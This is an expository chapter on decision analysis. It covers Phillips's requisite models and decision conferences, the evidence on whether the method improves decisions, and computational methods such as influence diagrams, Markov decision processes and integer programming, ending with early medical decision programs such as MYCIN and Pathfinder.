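Howard also expected analysts to build more than one model. He compared the first, the pilot model, to a wind-tunnel model of an aeroplane, which looks little like the finished product but helps show what matters most. The second is like the first aeroplane that flies, bugs included. Only the third has to stand up to criticism, and his test for it was that no part should be so weak that extra work would do more good there than elsewhere. This test helps an analyst decide where to work next, but not when to stop.

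### When a model is good enough

Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, explains when to stop working on a model, using an idea he first reached in the early 1980s. He calls a model "requisite" when its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem. In practice, he stops when the people working on it have no new intuitions about the problem. He later added a second sign, that the person responsible for the decision no longer feels uneasy about it.

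The idea came from a British manufacturer whose best-selling product, the source of 70% of its revenue, had nearly killed a user. The managing director wanted to change to a safer design before the government banned the old one. For 11 months he put versions of the proposal to his board, which rejected every one. He then hired Phillips to find a way to speed things up.

Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree with two options, a new design or the old one. The events were when a rival technology might start to threaten the product, when the company's own new technology would be ready, and how well the product would sell. When the managing director saw the tree, he remembered that the company's last product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added an event for a clear or a troubled launch to the branch for the new design. The final tree had 20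 paths for the new product and 30 for the old. Its expected values were:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| New design, clear launch (probability 0.6) | £88.8 million |
| New design, troubled launch (probability 0.4) | £70.8 million |
| New design overall | £81.6 million |
| Old design | £77.2 million |

Phillips doesn't state the figure for a troubled launch, but it can be calculated from the others. The two designs were so close that Phillips wasn't surprised the board had found it hard to choose.

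The managing director saw how much depended on the launch and asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million to ensure a clear one. That was the difference between the value of a clear launch (£88.8 million) and that of the old product (£77.2 million). Phillips said yes, but that sum is too high. The new design was worth £81.6 million without extra spending, so guaranteeing a clear launch would add only £7.2 million. Paying £11.6 million for the guarantee would leave him no better off than keeping the old product. The managing director thought he could get close to a guarantee for less than half that amount. If he spent £5.8 million, the chance of a clear launch would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.92 to justify the expense.

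Three board members disagreed with some of the probabilities. Phillips had the tree on a portable computer, so the board could try the members' figures at once. The new product still came out ahead with any two of their changes. It lost to the old product only with all three, and nobody at the table believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting, and the company hired a consultant to work on it.

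The members never agreed on the probabilities. For eleven months they had treated every disagreement as a reason to wait, but with the tree they could see that none of their disagreements was large enough to change the choice. The story is good evidence that a tree can break a deadlock, but the account ends with the vote and the consultant, so it doesn't show whether the new product earned more than the old one would have.

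Phillips's rule for stopping has a weakness too. The students in the experiments on objectives had also run out of ideas when they stopped writing, and they had missed half of what mattered to them. A group can stop having new thoughts because the model is complete or because everyone is thinking along the same lines. Before the group stops, it would be wise for someone to say that important things are still missing and ask for five more.

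### Decision conferences

The board meeting was an early example of what analysts now call a decision conference, in which the people who have to solve a problem build and test the model together. Phillips credits the idea to Cameron Peterson, the technical director of Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm near Washington. In the 1970s, Peterson expected the head of Westinghouse's elevator division to bring a few senior colleagues to a workshop, but about 20 managers arrived. He worked with all of them for three days. His staff wrote up the results in the evenings, and everyone went home with a report that the whole group had accepted.

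A facilitator runs the meeting and builds the model on a screen, and the group supplies the content. Phillips insists that the facilitator must never tell the clients what to do. In one of his cases, a British company had paid consultants to work out whether it needed a new factory. The consultants interviewed key people, built a model on their own, and presented the best course of action. The company felt that they had missed the real problem. Phillips then held a decision conference with the same people, using much of the same information. The group tried out different futures for the company's main product and decided to refurbish an existing factory instead.

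The case that most changed Phillips's view of models involved Robb Wilmot, who ran Britain's largest computer company, International Computers Ltd, and had £200 million to spend on alternatives to mainframes. A few days after a decision conference, Wilmot asked to go through the model again. He changed one assumption after another, looked at the results, and suddenly announced that he knew what to do. He was delighted to "try out the future before I have to live it". Phillips never found out what Wilmot decided and doesn't think it matters.

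This is very different from folding back a tree and taking the branch with the highest value. Phillips now sees a model as a safe place to explore what might happen, and says that there is often no single correct answer. Keeney holds a milder version of this view, that an analysis gives answers for the model and the person must still judge how far they apply to the real problem. Phillips's version makes it hard to say what would count as a failure, since Wilmot's conference would have looked just as successful if he had then made a terrible choice.

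Discussion may also harm a group's judgments. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, review two relevant experiments. In 1971 Moskowitz had people judge credit risks from evidence of known reliability. Groups that had to reach agreement through discussion scored 0.63 on a measure where 1 is ideal, while the simple average of individual judgments scored 0.90. In 1973 Gustafson and colleagues found that groups of four did best when each member wrote down an estimate, discussed it with the others, and then wrote down a new one. When people talked before writing anything, their errors were about 45% larger, no better than when they did not talk at all. A facilitator should therefore collect everyone's probabilities before the discussion starts.

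### Does the procedure lead to better decisions?

Fischer and colleagues tried to find out for the American armed forces whether these methods improve actual decisions. Edwards had invented one of the methods under review and Kelly worked for Peterson's firm, so both had reason to give a favourable answer. But the team admitted in its preface that nobody could tell "if, or by how much, actual decisions were improved", because busy commanders won't run their operations as experiments, most important decisions happen only once, and good decisions can turn out badly.

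A case that Phillips worked on in 2009 illustrates the last problem. The European Medicines Agency had to choose between approving vaccines for the H1N1 flu pandemic at the end of September, with incomplete trial data, and waiting another month. Its experts built a tree with 24 possible futures. The expected number of deaths and serious illnesses was 216,500 for September and 291,547 for October. Waiting would have been better only if the chance that the disease turned out to be moderate was above 0.84, which nobody at the first meeting believed. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic then proved to be much milder than the one in 1918. The severity of the pandemic, whether mild or severe, couldn't show whether the agency had chosen well.

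Experiments can avoid this problem by setting tasks with known answers, though they usually test one part of the procedure at a time. Edwards's method, which he proposed in the early 1960s and called probabilistic information processing, or PIP, is the best-studied example. People judge each piece of evidence separately, by saying how many times more likely it would be if one hypothesis were true than if another were. A computer then combines the judgments by Bayes' theorem:

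odds after the evidence = odds before × (how many times more likely the evidence is)

On the prospector's plot, for example, the odds of soaking against dry are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. A closed structure is five times as likely on a soaking plot as on a dry one, so finding one raises the odds to 2.

In 1966 Kaplan and Newman asked people to work out the target of an imaginary bombing raid from where the bombs had fallen. PIP gave the true target a probability 0.2 to 0.3 higher than people did unaided. The strongest support comes from Wheeler's 1972 thesis, in which people judged which of two sources had produced a set of numbers. Unaided judgments were far too cautious, while PIP came close to the ideal answer. In a more realistic study, people judged the plans of nations in an imaginary future. PIP was more confident than unaided judgment, but there was no true answer to show whether that confidence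 was justified.

Splitting a judgment into parts can also make it worse. Domas and Peterson found in 1972 that intuition did better than PIP when pieces of evidence overlapped. Suppose two people read the same seismic record and both report a closed structure. PIP would multiply by five twice and put the odds of soaking to dry at 10, although the second report adds almost nothing. People handle such repetition better than a formula that assumes there is none. Schum, Southard and Wombolt avoided this problem by having people group related evidence and judge each group as a whole. With six pieces of evidence this did no better than intuition, but with more it did substantially better. The method seems to help most when there is too much evidence to hold in mind and the person can tell which pieces belong together.

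Stating probabilities as numbers can be useful even if nobody calculates with them. Kelly and Peterson, who worked with American intelligence analysts, asked two of them what they had meant by writing in a joint report that a ceasefire was holding but "could be broken in the next week". One had meant a 30% chance that it would break down and the other 80%, and they hadn't known that they disagreed until they were asked.

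Evidence from real organisations is plentiful but weaker. *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990–2001* (Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner, 2002) describes 86 published applications from 16 journals. Some report very large benefits, such as tens of billions of dollars from an analysis of research projects for the American gas industry and hundreds of millions from a system for managing oil and gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico. These figures are estimates by people who believe in the method, and they depend on a guess about what would have happened without it. Organisations also have little reason to publish an analysis that went wrong.

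Some of the gains that a decision analysis predicts are not real. Phillips helped a drug company choose among options for 12 projects, and the recommended plan was estimated to be worth $1.37 billion more than the existing one after allowing for the chance of failure. That figure is probably too high because it came from the same estimates used to choose the plan. For example, two projects might each be worth 10, with estimates that are equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Someone who picks the project with the higher estimate will expect 12 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, or 11 on average, but will get 10. Such disappointment is more likely when there are many options.

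Other reports are about satisfaction or convenience. US Marine Corps officials said that a model for rating the readiness of their units was the best method yet and cut the work of evaluation by about 75%. An army team comparing radio systems reached the same result with a table of weighted scores as with an elaborate simulation, in a third of the time and at a tenth of the cost. Neither report shows whether the marines fought better or the army bought a better radio.

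Agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In 2005 a British government committee used decision conferences to compare ways of dealing with radioactive waste. Burying it deep underground came out best, and for the first time all nine members agreed. One of them, Pete Wilkinson, a former chair of Greenpeace UK, had always said he would never allow it. He told Phillips he had changed his mind "because all the other options are worse!" The government accepted the recommendation in 2006 but still hadn't chosen a site by 2025.

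A fair field test would need many similar decisions with recorded results. An oil company that drills a hundred plots a year could randomly assign half of its teams to use the procedure, let the other half decide as usual, and compare their profits after a few years. Without a test like this, the case for the procedure rests on experiments on its parts, the principles behind it, and the opinions of people who have used it.

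### Bent answers and soft objectives

People who have watched analysts at work often complain that an analysis can produce whatever answer the client wants. The managing director with the unsafe product had made up his mind before he hired Phillips, and he guided his managers towards agreement on the probabilities. Keefer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an oil company had to decide what to do with a refinery it had shut down. The analysis supported the managers who already wanted to hold on until somebody made a substantial offer, and they got their way. A small change in one probability can also reverse a close decision. In the oil problem, a geologist who is keen to drill at once can make that the recommended choice by putting the chance of a dry hole at 0.45 instead of 0.5.

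The usual reply is that a model makes this kind of bias easier to catch, because anyone can change the numbers. A sceptic on the manufacturer's board could have worked out that the old design was better only if the probability of a clear launch was below about 0.36, well under the 0.6 in the tree. Someone who distrusts the managing director can still judge whether he is likely to be that wrong. It also helps to have different people supply different inputs. In the study of radioactive waste, technical experts scored the options, while local governments, members of the public and other groups set the weights, so nobody controlled both. Deep disposal came out best with each group's weights, and it still did when the analysts replaced the scores with ones less favourable to it.

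This reply works for numbers but is less convincing for how the problem is framed. A board can test any probability in the tree, but the tree had only two options, both proposed by the person who wanted one of them. Sensitivity analysis wouldn't have revealed a third, such as selling the product only to trained users. The best protection is to include people with different interests when the group draws up its options and objectives.

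The other complaint is that analysis favours whatever is easy to count. Raiffa saw this happen at the RAND Corporation. Keeney replies that every analysis depends on subjective judgments from the start, since people cannot learn their objectives from an instrument. He thinks that an analysis that leaves these judgments out to look objective is often "close to worthless". Most soft objectives can be scored if someone defines a scale for them. The radioactive waste study rated flexibility on a scale from 1 to 9, and experts described what the two ends and the middle would look like in practice.

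Phillips's drug company tested what happens without such scales. A plan based only on money left out too many drugs for patients with no good treatment, while one based only on medical need missed too many chances to make a profit. When the managers weighed both, along with each drug's future potential, they got a plan they could accept with a few changes.

Even so, a soft objective can count only if somebody thinks of it, and the experiments with business students suggest that people miss many of them. Adding more objectives isn't a good solution either. The Marine Corps model had up to 800 ratings, which Fischer and colleagues thought was probably far more than it needed. The radioactive waste committee instead met once more after the model was finished, without the analysts, to consider the question as a whole. Phillips doesn't know how the members managed this, because the model held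 more information than one person can keep in mind, but the meeting gave them a chance to raise anything that the 26 criteria had left out.

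## Turning the procedure into a computer program

The radioactive waste model contained more information than any committee member could keep in mind, and a problem of that size needs a computer. Decision analysis suits a computer because the recommendation follows by arithmetic once people have supplied their judgments. A program will give the same recommendation to anyone who enters the same judgments.

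### Folding back as a short routine

The prospector's hand calculation used one rule for each kind of point in the tree. Written as a routine, the rules are:

```
value(node):
    if node is an end point:
        return its utility

    if node is a chance node:
        total = 0
        for each branch of node:
            total = total + probability(branch) × value(next node)
        return total

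    if node is a decision node:
        find value(next node) for each branch
        mark the branch with the highest value
        return that value
```

The routine is recursive, so to find the value of a node, it first runs itself on every node that the branches lead to. If the prospector starts it at the first node of the oil tree, it runs 26 times, once for each of the 5 decision nodes, 5 chance nodes and 16 end points. It returns 22.5, and the marked branches are the best plan. The code doesn't refer to oil, so it also solves the raincoat problem.

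By 1971 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, had a program of this kind called TREE. But Miller (1974) points out in *Software Development for Decision Analysis* that such programs still left the user to work out the probabilities. The prospector would have had to apply Bayes' theorem before using one.

### A million paths or 80 numbers

Suppose a decision involves 20 uncertain events, each of which either happens or doesn't. The number of paths through the tree doubles with every event, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths before counting any choices. A computer can average over these in a moment, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. Each event needs one probability for every combination of earlier outcomes, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 judgments.

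Most of these judgments would repeat one another. The price of oil may depend on demand and politics, but it doesn't depend on whether the drill bit breaks. If each event depends directly on at most two earlier ones, at most four probabilities describe it, one for each combination of those two. The first event has none before it and the second has only one, so all 20 events need at most 1 + 2 + (18 × 4) = 75 probabilities. Multiplying one probability for each event gives the probability of any of the million paths.

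The saving grows with the number of events. A computer that handles a billion paths a second would need 13 days for 50 events and about 37 years for 60, but 240 probabilities are enough to describe all 60 events.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram shows which things depend directly on which others. Its inventors first used one in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information the US Defense Intelligence Agency had collected. As they recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree. They wanted smaller trees that needed fewer probabilities, and found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers understand one another.

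The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored the computer work, giving SRI a $155,000 contract in June 1974 to develop software for decision making. Miller lists an internal memorandum from that October called "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", where coalescence means merging repeated parts of a tree. Howard and Matheson gave a full account of influence diagrams in a 1981 paper.

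An influence diagram has decision nodes for choices, chance nodes for events and a value node for the payoff. What an arrow means depends on where it ends:

| Arrow ends at | Meaning | Example from the oil problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance node | The probabilities may depend on the node where the arrow starts | Oil → Result |
| Decision node | The person knows this when choosing | Result → Drill |
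| Value node | The payoff depends on this | Oil → Payoff |

The arrows may not form a loop. The complete diagram of the oil problem has five nodes and seven arrows:

- **Test** (decision): no arrows in
- **Oil** (chance): no arrows in
- **Result** (chance): arrows from Test and Oil
- **Drill** (decision): arrows from Test and Result
- **Payoff** (value): arrows from Test, Oil and Drill

The drilling decision appears once here but four times in the tree. If the prospector doesn't test, Result is certain to take a fourth value, "no report".

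Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows one thing to depend on another, while leaving it out rules the dependence out. There is no arrow from Drill to Oil because drilling doesn't change what is in the ground, and none from Oil to Drill because the prospector has to choose without knowing what is there. Adding an unnecessary arrow between two events only makes the analysis less efficient, but omitting a necessary one may lead to the wrong answer.

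An arrow between chance nodes doesn't have to represent a cause. Daniel Owen, an SRI analyst whose talk Howard and Matheson reprint, gave the example of a manager who is unsure what it will cost to make a product in a new plant. A competitor has a similar plant, so learning the competitor's cost would change the manager's estimate, even though neither cost affects the other.

### Solving the diagram

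Howard and Matheson converted the diagram into a tree and solved the tree. Shachter (1986), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, showed how to skip the tree. The algorithm removes one node at a time until only the payoff is left, using three operations:

- **Average out a chance node** if its only arrow leads to the value node.
- **Maximise over a decision node** if its only arrow leads to the value node and the person will know everything else the value depends on.
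- **Reverse an arrow between two chance nodes** by Bayes' theorem, if no other chain of arrows leads from the first to the second.

In the oil diagram, the algorithm can't start with either of the first two operations. It can't average out Oil because Oil has an arrow to Result as well as to Payoff. It can't maximise over Drill because the payoff depends on Oil, which the prospector doesn't know when deciding.

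The algorithm therefore begins by reversing the arrow from Oil to Result. Both nodes must first rest on the same information, so Oil gains an arrow from Test to match the one that Result already has. Bayes' theorem then turns the geologist's judgments into the probability of each test result and the probability of oil after each result. If there is no test, the oil keeps its prior probabilities. The remaining steps are:

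| Step | Payoff then depends on | Value in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Oil → Result | Test, Oil, Drill | As in the end points of the tree |
| Average out Oil | Test, Result, Drill | Drilling after a closed structure: 77.5 |
| Maximise over Drill | Test, Result | No structure −10, open 22.9, closed 77.5; no test 20 |
| Average out Result | Test | Test 22.5; no test 20 |
| Maximise over Test | Nothing | 22.5 |

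The order of the steps determines what the prospector knows at each choice. A program that maximised over Drill before averaging out Oil would pick the better choice separately for dry, wet and soaking plots. It would value the plot at 55 without a test, as if the prospector already knew how much oil was there. A program that averaged out Result before maximising over Drill would have to make the same choice for all three results, as if the prospector had not seen the result. It would choose to drill, and would value the branch for testing at only 10.

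An analyst can find the value of information by adding an arrow and solving the diagram again. An arrow from Oil to Drill, for example, gives the same 35 for perfect information as the hand calculation.

Howard and Matheson did the same for a chemical that might cause cancer. They assumed that a computer could already solve a diagram an analyst had drawn on a screen. The options were to ban, restrict or permit the chemical, and restricting it was best, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. By adding one arrow to the diagram, they found that knowing how carcinogenic the chemical was would be worth $1.1 million. Knowing how much of it people were exposed to would be worth $0.4 million, and knowing both would be worth $1.38 million. An imperfect laboratory test of carcinogenicity would be worth $0.24 million. An imperfect test of exposure would be worth nothing, because restricting the chemical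 would remain best whatever the result.

### Bayesian networks

An influence diagram with only chance nodes is a Bayesian network, which computer scientists use to update probabilities. For example, in a network with only Oil and Result, entering "closed structure" as the result raises the probability of a soaking plot from 0.2 to 0.417.

A program for Bayesian networks (also known as belief networks) can also solve influence diagrams. Cooper (1988), in *A method for using belief networks as influence diagrams*, showed how to convert one into the other. The method replaces the payoff with an event called "success", whose probability is the utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For drilling without a test, the worst amount is −70 and the best is 200, so a wet plot, at 50, gives success a probability of 120/270, or 0.444. The program then sets the decision to each option in turn and computes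 the probability of success, which is 0.333 for drilling and 0.259 for walking away. The justification for expected utility replaces amounts with chances of the best consequence in the same way.

Bayesian networks became far better known than influence diagrams among researchers who build reasoning programs. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, argues that influence diagrams had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning because they first appeared without formal foundations for independence and efficient calculation, which Bayesian networks had by definition. Judea Pearl did much to develop Bayesian networks, so he isn't a neutral judge. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, described influence diagrams as well known in artificial intelligence, both in theoretical work and in systems that make decisions automatically.

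### Decisions that repeat

The oil problem ends after two choices. Many problems go on, and a tree copes badly with them. Suppose the prospector strikes oil and must decide every year whether to overhaul the pump. Amounts are in thousands of dollars:

- A good pump earns 10 if the prospector leaves it alone. It is still good the next year with probability 0.8, and otherwise worn.
- A worn pump earns 4 if left alone, and stays worn.
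- An overhaul loses 5 that year, and the pump is good the next year.

A tree for 20 years has 267,914,296 paths, but the same few situations recur throughout it. At the start of a year, only the pump's condition (good or worn) and the number of years left matter, so a program needs only 2 × 20 = 40 values. Miller noted that without this coalescence, a process of this kind would need an infinitely large tree.

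A problem with this structure is a Markov decision process. The condition is that the next state depends only on the present state and choice, and not on how the process got there. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the theory in the 1950s, and Ronald Howard published a book on it in 1960, before he took up decision analysis. Next to the rule for a single decision, Bellman's equation looks familiar:

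- **One decision:** best value = max over a of Σ P(s) × u(a, s)
- **Repeated decisions:** V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here a is the option and s is the state. In the first rule, the sum is over the possible states. In the second, r is what the option earns this year, s′ is next year's state, and V is the value of being in a state and choosing well from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes next year's money worth less than this year's.

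If γ is 0.9 and the pump is worthless after the last year, a program can start from the end and work backwards:

| Years left | Good pump | Worn pump, leave it | Worn pump, overhaul it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | **4** | −5 |
| 2 | 17.9 | **7.6** | 4 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 10.8 | **11.1** |
| No end | 77.1 | 62.0 | **64.4** |

The prospector should leave a worn pump alone with one or two years left, and overhaul it with three or more. Under the one-decision rule, the prospector would always leave it alone, because an overhaul never pays for itself in the same year. When the process has no end, the program repeats the calculation until the values settle. Each round cuts the largest possible error by a tenth, so 42 rounds bring these values within 1 of the final ones.

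The method depends on having few states. If the chance of wear depends on how many overhauls the pump has had, that number has to be part of the state. Someone who manages 20 pumps from one shared budget has to plan for every combination of good and worn pumps, which is again 1,048,576 cases.

### When nobody can see the state

The prospector may be unable to tell whether the pump is worn without taking it apart. Suppose the probability that it is worn is 0.2, and that 70% of worn pumps and 10% of good ones give a low pressure reading. After a low reading, the probability that the pump is worn rises to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or about 0.64, and the prospector has to choose on that basis.

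The Swedish engineer Karl Åström studied this version, now known as a partially observable Markov decision process, in 1965. Bellman's equation still holds if a belief b, which gives the probability of each state, takes the place of the state:

V(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)]

Here o is what the person observes, such as a low reading, and b′ is the posterior belief afterward. The oil problem is a small example in which the ground never changes and the seismic test is an option whose only immediate effects are to cost money and produce an observation.

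A belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so a table can't list them all, but the best value can be described with straight lines. In the sensitivity analysis of the oil problem, the value of each main plan was a straight line in the chance of a dry hole, and the prospector took the plan whose line was highest of the four. The same holds for any problem of this kind with a fixed number of steps, though the number of lines can grow very fast. With n lines for the later steps, A options and O possible observations, one more step can produce A × nᴼ lines. With two options and three observations, 4 lines can become as many as 128 after one step and more than 4 million after two. A program can drop any line that is never the highest, but too many may still remain.

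### What still takes too long

Influence diagrams shorten the description of a problem, but solving it can still take a very long time, partly because reversing arrows makes the tables larger. Suppose all events are two-valued, an arrow runs from X to Y, three other events influence X, and a different three influence Y. The tables for X and Y hold 24 probabilities. After the reversal, X and Y each depend on all six other events, and X also depends on Y, so the tables hold 192.

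Shachter's algorithm also assumes that the person remembers everything they knew and chose earlier. This assumption fails when people who can't share information make separate decisions. Suppose two partners who cannot reach each other must each send a crew to the north or the south site. They earn 3 if both choose north, 2 if both choose south, and nothing otherwise. If both start with south, neither gains by changing alone, so a program that improves one choice at a time stops there and earns 2 instead of 3. The standard method in Hugin, a commercial program, changes one choice at a time and can therefore miss the best strategy.

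Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, proved that the problem is NP-hard without the assumption of perfect memory. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even when each event has few possible values and the program never has to consider many events together. For these simple cases, one method can come as close to the best strategy as the user likes in a reasonable number of steps, but *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) reports that the method's constants are too large for problems of any size. Such proofs concern the hardest cases, and many problems are easier. The exact algorithm of Mauá and colleagues solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible strategies.

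Recent work relies on general-purpose software for integer programs, which are problems with yes-or-no variables and straight-line formulas. The oil problem shows how the translation works. After paying for the test, let n, o and c be 1 if the prospector plans to drill after no structure, an open structure and a closed structure, and 0 if not. The program then has to maximise

−10 − 12.5n + 11.5o + 21c,

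and the answer is n = 0 and o = c = 1, for a value of 22.5. The translation can also handle the bank that refuses any plan with more than a 10% chance of a dry hole, which folding back couldn't do. The user adds the condition

0.30n + 0.15o + 0.05c ≤ 0.10,

and the software returns the plan worth 11, which is to drill only after a closed structure.

In *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, Topias Terho and colleagues reduce the number of variables by using one for each combination of things the person can observe or choose, instead of one for each complete path. They timed this on 50 random oil problems of each size, in which the prospector picks any of several tests before drilling:

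| Tests available | New formulation | Older formulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 seconds | 48 and 272 seconds |
| 6 | 10 seconds | 804 and 1,878 seconds |
| 7 | 107 seconds | No solution within an hour |
| 8 | Out of memory (16 gigabytes) | No solution within an hour |

Each extra test multiplies the number of variables by about eight, so a faster method can handle only one or two more tests. A faster method can still help when quantities vary continuously, because a program has to divide them into levels, and using too few levels can lead to a worse recommendation. On a turbine maintenance problem, the new method solved all 50 cases with six levels for each quantity, in an average of 1,111 seconds. The older methods solved no case with more than four levels.

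*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) includes an algorithm that automates some of the drawing. It starts from a graph of causes and effects and a statement of how much value each variable adds directly. For each variable that adds value of its own, and not only through its effects, the algorithm creates a value node with arrows from that variable and its direct effects. A person still has to supply the causes and the values, which is usually the harder part.

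### When to stop calculating

Even a fast calculation costs money. James Matheson's 1968 paper *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, which Howard and Matheson reprint, treats a calculation as a purchase of information, like the seismic test. It reuses Howard's example of the company that bids for a contract without knowing its own cost. If that cost could be anything up to $1 million, the company's expected profit is $281,250.

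Suppose a full analysis would narrow the company's opinion about its cost in one of two ways, with equal probability. The company would then expect a cost of either $333,000 or $667,000, and bid about $1.17 million or $1.33 million respectively. Averaged over the two outcomes, its expected profit rises to $284,722, so the analysis is worth about $3,470. Paying consultants $20,000 for it would waste most of the money, even if they did it well.

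Matheson also considered building the model but running only a few random simulations instead of solving it completely. In this example, a single simulated cost is worth about $1,160, a third of the value of the full analysis. The company should keep running simulations only while the next result is worth more than the price of producing it.

The time a calculation takes can matter more than the money it costs. Eric Horvitz, who wrote the 2005 editorial, worked on this problem in the 1980s, and medical emergencies were a leading example. Suppose a program can recommend a treatment now, based on a rough probability, with an expected utility of 0.80. Two more minutes of calculation would raise this to 0.83 if the patient's condition stayed the same, but each minute of delay lowers it by 0.02. Waiting gives 0.79, so the program should recommend the treatment now, even though the longer calculation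 would be more accurate.

Deciding whether to calculate is itself a calculation, so a program that always made this decision before calculating would never act. It needs a quick estimate of how much further calculation is likely to help, such as the average improvement from the same calculation on earlier problems.

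## Programs that have chosen actions this way

When a program chooses by expected utility, its advice depends on where its options, events, values and probabilities come from. Specialists supplied nearly all of these for the medical programs of the 1970s and 1980s. Some newer programs get most of them from a language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language.

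### Kidney failure

In the mid-1960s Raiffa worked closely with William Schwartz, a chief of medicine and an enthusiastic convert to decision analysis. Schwartz made his ward rounds with a hand calculator and half a dozen students, and would almost draw a decision tree for a patient and work backwards through it. He wanted every doctor to take a course in the method. Raiffa had a more modest plan, which was for medical researchers to write textbooks on how to treat each type of illness, with the decision trees in the appendices.

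Raiffa proposed that specialists judge the probabilities and values in advance for a typical patient, while Schwartz wanted the doctor on the ward to judge them for each patient, who might be frailer than most or more afraid of surgery. Raiffa thought he had the better argument in 1970, but he later wrote that small, fast computers had proved Schwartz right. This is only partly convincing, because a doctor with a fast computer still has to judge how likely each cause of the illness is and what the patient most wants to avoid.

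Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973), in *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, complained that medical schools concentrated on facts and gave little formal attention to how doctors should combine them. That year Anthony Gorry, Jerome Kassirer, Alvin Essig and Schwartz also published a program for acute kidney failure, in which the kidneys suddenly stop working. The program began with questions and tests that carried almost no risk. It used a full decision analysis only when the remaining tests and treatments could harm the patient.

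An invented case shows why the second stage needs values as well as probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the cause is a blockage, which a surgeon can remove. Otherwise, it is damage that usually heals by itself. One test always finds a blockage if there is one, but it may cause an infection, and that risk lowers the utility of every result by 2 points out of 100.

| Option | Blockage (0.2) | Damage (0.8) | Expected utility |
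|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 90 | 78 |
| Operate | 85 | 60 | 65 |
| Test, then operate only on a blockage | 83 | 88 | 87 |

The test is the best choice here. Compared with waiting, it gains 55 points if there is a blockage and loses 2 points either way, so it is worth doing if the chance of a blockage is above about 3.6%. A program that calculated only the most probable cause would output "damage" and give no reason to look further.

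Norman Betaque and Gorry's 1971 paper, *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem*, reports their test of an earlier program for the same condition, which also used experts' judgments of likelihoods and preferences. The program made the same decisions as expert clinicians in about 90% of the cases. This is a good result, but agreement with experts doesn't show whether patients would do better. If the experts share a mistake, a program that copies it scores higher than one that avoids it.

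### What MYCIN's rules left out

Other medical programs of the 1960s and early 1970s used probabilities only to diagnose, for example to find the cause of severe abdominal pain. They assumed that a patient has exactly one disease and that, once the disease is known, knowing one symptom doesn't help predict another. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that most of these programs did well in evaluations, and that several diagnosed more accurately than experienced physicians.

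Critics replied that the problems were too small to be realistic. One group showed that accuracy fell considerably as a program used more symptoms, and traced this to the second assumption. Under that assumption, the program double-counts symptoms that usually occur together, just as Edwards's method double-counted overlapping evidence.

Many researchers turned to rules instead. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended treatment for blood infections and meningitis. Its builders worked with medical experts to write its several hundred if–then rules. A rule could include a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that showed how much the "if" part should raise or lower belief in the "then" part.

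One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Tetracycline binds to calcium and can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule left out that reason. Its strength had to reflect both the probability of staining and how bad stained teeth are compared with an uncured infection. A pharmacologist can estimate the probability, but the comparison is a matter for the child's parents.

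William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, but his program, GUIDON, couldn't justify the rules because MYCIN contained no record of the understanding behind them. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders regretted that the rules did not separate causal links from rules of thumb.

Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986), in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, showed how to take a MYCIN rule apart by treating it as the answer to a decision problem. Edward Shortliffe had helped to create MYCIN. The paper uses calculations and plots from a decision-analysis program to examine when following the rule is the better choice. With invented numbers for the tetracycline rule, the reasoning goes like this:

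1. The options are tetracycline and the next best drug.
2. Suppose tetracycline stains the teeth of 30% of young children, and the parents think stained teeth are a twentieth as bad as a failed treatment. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, in units of one failed treatment.
3. Tetracycline is the better choice only if it raises the chance of a cure by more than 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

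If another drug works equally well, which is common, the rule against tetracycline gives the right advice. If the bacteria resist every other drug and tetracycline raises the chance of a cure by 20 points, the rule gives bad advice, because parents who think stained teeth are half as bad as a failed treatment would need a gain of only 15 points to choose the drug. The rule contains none of these numbers, so a doctor who uses it can't tell when a patient is an exception.

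Rules were still useful because they were quick to apply and experts found them easier to state than thousands of probabilities. A rule does much the same job as the textbooks Raiffa wanted, but without an appendix of decision trees.

### Pathfinder

Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion argued in a 1988 survey that researchers in artificial intelligence had been too quick to dismiss decision theory. Influence diagrams and Bayesian networks had since let researchers describe large problems without assuming that every piece of evidence is independent. Horvitz was then working on Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope.

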